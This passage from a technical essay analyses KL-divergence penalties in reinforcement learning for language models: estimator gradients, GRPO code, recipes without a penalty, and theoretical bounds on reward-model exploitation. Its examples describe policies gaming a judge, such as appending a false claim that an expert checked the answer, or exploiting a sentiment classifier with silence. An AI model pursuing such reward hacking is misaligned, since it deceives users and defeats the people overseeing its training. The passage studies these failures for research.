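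Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, the same expression that $k_1$ produces in the reward. So $k_2$ gives the right gradient when used in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues present this equivalence as new, although Tang and Munos had derived it a few months earlier.

Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi$. Averaged over fresh samples, this is the gradient of the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. (Tang and Munos call it the reverse KL because it reverses the intended order.) GRPO's usual code therefore applies this penalty instead of the one in its formula, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

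The two openings illustrate the differences. Suppose the policy is controlled by a single adjustable number, the log-odds of starting with "Certainly!". The correct KL gradient with respect to this number is 0.198. Because the gradient is positive, the penalty pushes the policy back towards using the word less.

| Estimator | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|
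| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.400 | −0.202 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty drives the policy *away* from the reference model. In the first table, the $k_3$ penalty is 0.14 for "Certainly!" and 2.39 for the opening the policy has almost stopped using, so optimising against these penalties alone eliminates that opening completely. Using $k_3$ in both places gives the correct gradient of 0.198, because the two columns are then the two terms of the full gradient.

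In the loss, $k_3$ is twice as strong as it should be in this example, but it can also be too weak. If the policy has raised a habit from 1% of responses to 50%, the correct gradient is 1.15 and $k_3$ gives 0.49. Liu and colleagues trace this to the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$. When the policy makes a token 50 times as likely as the reference model does, the factor is 3.9 under the intended penalty but 0.98 under $k_3$, where it can never exceed 1. When the policy makes a token 50 times rarer, the factors are −3.9 and −49 respectively. GRPO's usual penalty, like forward KL, therefore only mildly resists the growth of rare habits.

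Tang and Munos also show that this penalty works more or less by accident. Multiplying the $w-1$ in $k_3$ by any constant leaves the estimate correct on average, but it multiplies the gradient in the loss by that constant. If the constant is zero, the estimator becomes $k_1$ and the penalty vanishes. All the regularisation in GRPO's loss thus comes from a term added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos call this a bug, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL as one of several design choices.

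In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with $k_3$ in the loss converges to the optimum for a forward penalty rather than the intended one. In the three-response example, C received 79% of the output under the forward penalty and 50% under the intended penalty.

### Whole responses and old samples

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, and an early token affects the later terms in that sum. If opening with "Certainly!" leads into text on which the policy and the reference model disagree, the correct gradient also penalises "Certainly!" for that later disagreement. When the penalty is in the loss, programs normally differentiate each token's estimate separately and ignore this effect, so even $k_2$ gives only part of the gradient when applied token by token. Liu and colleagues prove their equivalence for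 a whole response treated as one action, which doesn't remove this problem. Putting $k_1$ in the reward avoids it, as long as each token's return includes the penalties on the tokens that follow.

How much this matters seems to depend on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with $\beta=0.001$. The correct token-level gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence, probably because the two directions of KL are almost equal at small distances. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model, so the two started far apart. In this experiment, $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced the intended divergence. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and gradients that took the whole response into account reduced it faster.

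Everything so far assumes that the responses are sampled from the current policy. When the optimiser takes several steps on one batch, the responses come from an older policy and the averages are no longer right. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ is still non-negative on tokens that were not sampled from the current policy, but it estimates neither direction of the KL. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each term by the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss have always left this out, whereas a penalty in the reward gets the correction from PPO. For a whole response, the weight is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can be extremely noisy, so implementations usually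 weight each token separately, which introduces some error.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* finds that $k_2$ in the loss is harmed less by old samples than $k_1$ or $k_3$. It also describes a hybrid that reports the value of $k_3$ for monitoring but uses the gradient of $k_2$.

### Testing the estimators

The largest comparison is in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. They sampled five responses per prompt, used fresh samples for every update, and tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions, but not $k_2$.

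With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, including the Llama runs at every $\beta$ except 0.1. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected from a gradient of zero. Liu and colleagues likewise found that training curves with and without $k_1$ in the loss were almost indistinguishable in a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\beta=0.5$. With $k_3$ in the reward, Shah and colleagues report partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ in both models, which they attribute to the estimator's bias and variance. The reversed sign in the example above may be how such a collapse starts.

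The remaining two configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, trained stably. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward gave the better models, by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the correct gradient should be the default. That seems right in principle, since it at least optimises the stated objective, but the margins are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, but the same $\beta$ restrains the policy by different amounts under the two estimators. A lower $\beta$ also gave higher accuracy in these experiments, so a configuration could win simply by restraining the policy less. Comparing the models at equal divergence would settle this. When Tang and Munos plotted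 reward against divergence, the two estimators gave similar curves, though at small divergences.

The effect on the variety of the policy's output is also unclear. Liu and colleagues found that the correct gradient, implemented as $k_2$ in the loss, left the policy slightly more random than $k_3$ did, but Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward made it less random than $k_3$ in the loss. In theory, the two correct versions, $k_2$ in the loss and $k_1$ in the reward, are equivalent for a single choice. The two studies used different models, values of $\beta$ and treatments of token sequences, any of which might explain the disagreement.

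In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a KL penalty helped most when the samples were old. Large training systems often generate responses on some machines while others update the weights, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (the maximum age of a sample, in updates). Training became unstable without a penalty. With $\beta=0.005$, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss each kept it stable. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, however, the same model did best with no penalty.

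The rewards in these experiments came from answer checkers, not language-model judges, so the results concern stability and accuracy. They don't show which estimator better limits the exploitation of a faulty score.

### Why values of β do not compare across papers

Tang and Munos set $\beta$ to 0.001, *DeepSeekMath* to 0.04, Liu and colleagues to 0.5, and Shah and colleagues to as much as 1. These values do not rank the runs by how tightly each was constrained.

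The scale of the reward is one reason, because only the ratio of $\beta$ to that scale affects the optimum. GRPO seems to solve the problem, because it divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Marking out of 10 instead of 1 then makes no difference. But the division introduces a new dependence. For one prompt, the update follows roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}\Big).$$

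Inside the brackets the reward has its original units, and the weight of the penalty is $\beta\sigma$. GRPO therefore weights the penalty differently for each prompt, depending on how much the scores in its group vary. The formula is approximate because $\sigma$ comes from the same few responses as the rewards.

| Scores in the group | $\sigma$ | Effective weight when $\beta=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
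| Half of the responses right, half wrong | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| One right response out of 64 | 0.124 | 0.005 |
| Judge's scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.0043 | 0.00017 |

The last row matters for judges because GRPO weakens the penalty most, relative to the score differences, when a judge can barely tell the responses apart, which is also when those differences are most likely to be noise or bias. As the policy learns to score well and its scores bunch together, $\sigma$ shrinks and so does the effective penalty. If all the scores are exactly equal, the reward term is zero and only the penalty acts.

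The effective weight of the penalty also depends on where it is applied. A program that subtracts the penalty from the reward *before* normalising divides both by the same number, so $\beta$ keeps its meaning in reward units. But if all four responses in a group are correct and score 1, they differ only in their estimated penalties, and normalisation scales those differences up to the size that differences in correctness would usually have. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using an advantage that subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards and doesn't divide by $\sigma$. Their $\beta=0.05$ therefore acts in raw reward units, while a GRPO run with the same value and half of its answers correct has an effective weight of 0.025.

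Averaging over tokens also causes confusion. If the policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats. A program that subtracts $\beta$ times the total from the reward therefore applies a penalty 1,000 times as large as one that subtracts $\beta$ times the average per token. When the penalty is in the loss, the averaging usually applies to the reward term as well, which preserves the balance between the two terms but changes how much each response counts. *DeepSeekMath* averages within each response first and then across responses. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch. For a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, the first method gives the two responses equal weight, while the second gives the long one nine times as much, so the penalty mostly restrains behaviour in long responses.

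A value of $\beta$ is specific to one codebase and one reward, so it is better to compare two runs by the divergence they reached, in nats per response, measured with the same estimator and the same reference model.

### Recipes without a penalty

Accuracy in these experiments tended to rise as the penalty got weaker, and many developers have therefore dropped it. DAPO removed the KL term from GRPO. Shah and colleagues say developers do this to give the model more freedom to explore and to save memory. A 7-billion-parameter reference model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 14 gigabytes, and removing it also saves a pass through that model for every response. Critique-GRPO, which adds written feedback to GRPO, leaves the penalty out as well.

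Recipes have continued to drop the KL penalty in 2026. Lambert reports in his lecture that the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) removes it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a training library, also appears to have deleted its KL loss. But Open Instruct, the codebase behind the OLMo run with $\beta=0$ described earlier, offers a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the loss.

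*Tmax* (2026) is a more informative case. It is a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Its 9-billion-parameter model completes 33% of the tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Lambert, who worked on the project, says the team found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The developers judged that the benefit didn't justify the lower reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty ($\beta=0$).

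The collapses in *Tmax* also had a different cause from the one the penalty addresses. Lambert says instabilities were absent when the model took fewer than 5 turns and increased beyond 10. In long tasks, part of a response may come from an older copy of the policy, and the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. The policy then learns from samples that don't match its own probabilities. The penalty affects this mismatch only indirectly. Developers therefore limit the distance between the policy and whatever produced the samples, for instance by ignoring tokens on which the two disagree too much. Like clipping, this doesn't limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model over the whole run.

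Lambert's explanation for the shift is that rewards from answer checkers are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which is plausible. If a unit test is hard to exploit, a large move away from the starting model is mostly a sign of learning. The same can't be assumed with a judge, so the success of mathematics and coding recipes without the penalty is weak evidence that a recipe with a judge would work without it. The exploration and memory savings gained by removing the penalty are equally attractive with a judge, but they don't make its score any more reliable.

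### Replacing the reference model

Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model it is measured against. *ProRL* (2025), a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs, periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Liu and colleagues say this keeps the benefits of a KL penalty in long runs without the loss of performance that led DAPO's developers to drop it. They add that *ProRL* uses $k_2$ in the loss, so its gradient is the intended one, at least token by token. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference model closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

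The formula for the optimum shows what a reset does. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) considers training in rounds, where the optimum of one round becomes the reference for the next. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $m$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_m(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Ten resets with $\beta=0.1$ therefore permit as much drift as eleven rounds' worth of reward, or a $\beta$ of about 0.009 without resets.

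In the three-response example, one round at $\beta=0.1$ raises C from 1% to 50%. A second round raises it to 99%, exactly as a single round at $\beta=0.05$ would. The divergence from the original model is then 4.48 nats, but the divergence from the current reference is only 0.63. A developer who monitors divergence from the current reference will see small values throughout the run, even as the policy moves steadily away from the original model.

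A penalty with resets therefore limits how far the policy drifts between resets but, given enough resets, not how far it drifts in total. (Real rounds usually end before they reach the optimum, so the drift per round is smaller than in the formula.) This can be a sensible compromise when the reward is reliable, because it keeps updates under control without holding a long run close to an outdated model. It is riskier with a judge, because if the policy has begun to exploit the judge by the time of a reset, the exploit becomes part of the reference model and the penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from it. Checking the policy against a gold reward before each reset would reduce that risk.

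### Staying close without a penalty

Policies trained without a KL penalty often stay closer to their starting point than one might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this comes from on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses. Many policies may solve a new task, and they claim that reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original.

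Suppose the starting model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by a geometric argument in 1%, and fails in the rest. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes, so it mostly reinforces algebra. The resulting policy uses algebra almost every time and diverges from the starting model by about 1.2 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook of geometric proofs would solve the problem equally well, but with a divergence of about 4.6 nats. Neither method uses a KL penalty here. Reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model because it trains on the model's own attempts instead of outside examples.

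To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at equal performance on the new task and measured how much of the model's earlier ability survived. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning preserved more, and that a curve fitted to the divergence between the original model and the trained one accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The divergence was measured on prompts from the new task, so it can be used to predict forgetting without testing the old abilities.

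Unlike supervised fine-tuning, on-policy training also lowers the probability of bad responses, which could have explained the result. The researchers varied the two factors separately in an ablation and found that training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference, while lowering the probability of bad responses had no discernible effect.

Lambert describes a navigation experiment that supports the same conclusion. In *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (2025), researchers trained a model to follow directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%, which suggests that the model lost a spatial skill it already had.

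This tendency can replace part of what a KL penalty does. If the penalty is meant to preserve old abilities while the model learns a task with a reliable reward, on-policy training may be enough, and a developer can check by measuring the divergence. *RL's Razor* uses the forward divergence, which is averaged over the original model's responses and is more sensitive to the loss of old behaviour than to the growth of rare behaviour. If a habit rises from 1% of responses to 50%, the forward divergence is 0.64 nats, while the reverse divergence is 1.61. A measure that predicts forgetting well could therefore understate the spread of an exploit.

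The tendency does not help when the score itself is wrong, either. It favours high-scoring policies near the starting model, and the smallest change that raises a judge's score may be to write more of the longer, more confident answers the model already sometimes produces. It also does not limit how far the policy can move over a long run. With a right-or-wrong reward, the push to change usually fades as the model improves, because more groups contain only correct responses, whose scores tie. A judge's scores rarely tie, so normalised advantages keep pushing the policy at full strength, and without a penalty nothing in the objective pulls it back.

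## Does a limit on KL divergence limit exploitation in theory?

A limit on KL divergence limits how far a scorer's errors can inflate the average reward. The tightness of this bound depends on the scorer's errors on responses that the reference model almost never produces, and those errors are the hardest to measure.

### The price of a rare exploit

Suppose that one response in a million from the reference model ends with an assurance that an expert has checked the answer. The judge scores these responses 0.5 higher than the rest, which all get the same score. A policy that always ends this way has a KL divergence of $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8 nats. Over a 500-token response, that is 0.028 nats per token, well below the 0.10 to 0.20 that *Pixelis* aimed for.

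The required KL divergence is low because it grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. An exploit a thousand times rarer would require just 6.9 nats more. Occasional use requires less, at about 1.1 nats for 10% of responses and 6.2 nats for half. The limits of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for their style tasks would allow this exploit in 48% and 76% of responses.

With a KL penalty instead of a budget, the closed-form optimum puts the exploit's odds at $10^{-6}\,e^{0.5/\beta}$.

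| $\beta$ | Share of responses using the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.036 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 94.5% |

The switch happens at $\beta=0.5/13.8$, or about 0.036. A developer who lowers $\beta$ in steps could see exploitation go from almost absent to almost total in a single step.

These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, though it needn't do so exactly. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within a KL budget and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward available there, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. But training does have to find the exploit. A run that samples a million responses from something close to the reference model has a 37% chance of never producing this exploit, in which case the policy avoids it by luck, whatever the value of $\beta$. Luck probably offers less protection in practice,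 because many exploits have milder, more common versions that lead up to them.

The figures also assume that the code applies the intended penalty and keeps the reward in its original units. GRPO's usual code in effect applies a forward KL penalty instead, under which the optimum at $\beta=0.05$ uses the exploit in 90% of responses rather than 2.2%. It also divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further.

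### Errors with light tails

The same algebra that gives the optimum also gives a guarantee. Let $X$ be the scorer's error on a response, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The best possible value of the penalised objective is $\beta\log Z$, and this holds for any reward function, so it holds if we treat the error itself as the reward. For every policy and every positive $\beta$, therefore,

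$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\ \le\ \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

Here $\beta$ is only a device in the proof, and we can choose whichever value makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose that the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ over the reference model's responses, or has tails no heavier than that. The right-hand side is then at most the average error under the reference model plus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}+\sigma^2/2\beta$. The best choice is $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, which gives

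$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X]+\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this argument for normally distributed rewards. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a divergence of 0.5 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.1, and a divergence of 8 nats by at most 0.4. Any gain in the judge's average score beyond that limit is real.

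A more general version needs only *light tails*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed. Kwa et al. prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, a bounded KL divergence bounds its average under the policy. As the divergence goes to zero, so does the difference between the quantity's averages under the policy and the reference model.

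A judge with a fixed scale meets this condition automatically, since its errors can't exceed the length of the scale. But when the errors aren't normally distributed, $\sigma$ has to be large enough to cover the tail, so it can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the example of the expert's assurance, the error has a standard deviation of 0.0005, while the smallest $\sigma$ for which the inequality holds is 0.095, almost 200 times as large. With that $\sigma$, the bound at 13.8 nats is 0.5, which is exactly the error of a policy that always uses the exploit. The inequality is therefore tight, but a developer can't estimate $\sigma$ from a sample. A developer who compared the judge with human ratings on 10,000 reference responses would have a 99% chance of never seeing the exploit.

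A bound on the error also does not guarantee that the true reward will rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that it does, but only under strong assumptions. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The independence matters a great deal. In their counterexample, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but its scores for ordinary ones, with quality between −1 and 1, carry a random error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the scorer is unbiased. Yet a response that scores 6 or more is about a million times likelier to be an ordinary one with a lucky error than one whose quality really is that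 high. As the threshold for the score rises, the average quality of the responses above it approaches 1, the top of the ordinary range, whereas with an independent error of the same kind it would keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but a very high score also favours the better responses within the ordinary range.)

A KL budget can also be too large for the data behind the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the true rewards of the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and learns about them only through $M$ pairwise comparisons. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

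$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\text{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Beyond a divergence of about $\log(2pM)$, the comparisons contain no information that could guide the policy further. With $M=300{,}000$ comparisons and $p=0.01$, this limit is 8.7 nats, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3 nats. The fraction $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody measures directly, so the formula is more useful for deciding how a KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons than for setting the budget itself.

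### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the reference model, then for any target $M$ and $\epsilon>0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from that model below $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of responses that score above it to $c/t$. These responses score at least $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

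$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)},$$

where $P(r>t)$ is the reference probability of scoring above $t$. For a heavy-tailed reward, $\log(1/P(r>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this cost vanishes as the threshold rises, while the gain in reward remains. The table compares a power law, $P(r>t)=t^{-3}$, with a light-tailed exponential distribution, $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$, for $c=1$. The average reward rises by about 1.5 in every row of the power-law column and by about 1 in every row of the exponential one.

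| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

The policy in the last row behaves almost exactly like the reference model, except that one response in a million has an extremely high score. If the true reward is light-tailed, the extra score must be error, because a light-tailed quantity can hardly change at such a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because users of such a policy would be no better off than with the reference model, but not necessarily worse off.

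The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may well not end at one. With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward, no optimal policy exists, because the sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which leaves some room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap. Under a cap, a policy can raise its reward by improving its ordinary responses, exploiting the scorer more often, or making each exploit more extreme. They argue that once the reward is large, the policy can raise it most by giving up quality to make its exploits more extreme.

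They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. The distribution of its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous, while the smaller model's scores for random sequences again looked normal. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.026. Selecting good responses from the chat model's ordinary output would raise reward far more at the same divergence.

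This evidence is reassuring about the specific theorem, but incomplete. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove a light-tailed error. Gao and colleagues had also found that reward models do get overoptimised, so something other than heavy tails must be the cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true quality.

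The theorem cannot apply in its strict form to a judge that marks from 1 to 10, because its scores are bounded. GRPO gives similar protection even when scores are unbounded, since after normalisation no response in a group of 64 can have an advantage above 7.9. But the exploit with the expert's assurance needed only half a point on a bounded scale, so ordinary exploitation remains possible even when bounding the scores rules out the catastrophic case.

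### A reference model that only imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question the assumption made so far that the reference model is safe to stay close to. Developers trust the behaviour of certain people, such as the careful writers of the training examples, and the reference model only predicts what those people would write. Cohen and colleagues ask whether keeping the policy close to the reference model also keeps it close to those people's behaviour.

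A limit on KL divergence doesn't limit exploitation in general, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose the people a reference model imitates never insult anyone, but the model, being uncertain about this, insults users in 1% of its responses. The divergence from the people to the reference model is 0.01 nats, so the reference model is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. A policy that also insults users 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the reference model, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

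Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that does Bayesian prediction over all computer programs, with a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a program $\ell$ bits long. For any simple event that has never happened before, such as the first message in a new format, each program that fits the data so far has a slightly longer counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the highest possible reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's weight is on programs that switch. After the event, a policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats.

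This divergence doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or how long the policy continues afterwards. The amount of data the imitator has seen affects it only indirectly, because with more data, more of the simple events have already occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

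The extra instructions in the theorem have to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. Even 100 bits, about a dozen characters of program text, would give a bound of 69 nats, far above the budgets that developers have used for single responses. The theorem is more of a concern for an agent with one budget for a long lifetime of actions, because the bound is a fixed total that does not grow with the number of actions.

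To see whether anything similar happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral, a language model that had received only pretraining. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the original Mixtral wrote the student's, and a sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies between 0 and 1. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak once the policy had found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the policy never learned anything. They therefore built the network so that its divergence could not exceed a budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

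With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. The classifier scored the student's silence as a neutral 0.5, and short empty turns left room for more of these rewards. The policy used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy followed the same strategy with partial success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat policy in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat policy in 85%.

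In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat policies and rose for the 20-nat ones, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. This is good advice for any exploit that requires some divergence to start, including the expert's assurance, which took over completely at 0.028 nats per token.

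The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian mixture of programs, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple remains untested. The experiment also had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. The runs do show that a strange behaviour, once started, can continue with little additional KL divergence from the reference model.

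Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator as a remedy. Suppose three models of the people's behaviour all fit the data, and they assign probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.1 to an action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these probabilities, while the pessimistic one takes the lowest, 0. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities across all actions then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A KL budget measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version for a language model, so the result remains theoretical.

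### Chi-squared divergence

Another remedy keeps the reference model but changes the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this definition. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use half of it:

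$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

If a policy raises the share of its responses that open with "Certainly!" from 50% to 90%, the first version gives 0.64 and the KL divergence is 0.37. The gap between the two measures is much larger for the one-in-a-million exploit.

| Share of responses using the exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared, first version |
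|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

With Huang and colleagues' definition, complete takeover costs about 500,000.

The stronger guarantee comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The change in average error equals the average, over the reference model's responses, of the error's deviation from its mean times $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$. The inequality limits this product, so

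$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X]\big|\ \le\ \text{std}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(X)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

This bound uses the ordinary standard deviation, which a developer can estimate from a sample when the error is bounded, and it assumes nothing about the tail except that the variance is finite. Missing the one-in-a-million exploit barely changes this estimate, whereas it ruined the estimate of $\sigma$ in the KL bound. The chi-squared bound also rules out catastrophic Goodhart when the error has finite variance. For the power law in the earlier table, the chi-squared divergence needed for the same gain rises from about 100 to about 10,000 as the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000, while the KL divergence needed falls.

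Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a statement about the true reward. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r$, above zero, over the reference model's behaviour. Write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the policy's gains over the reference model, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference model. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

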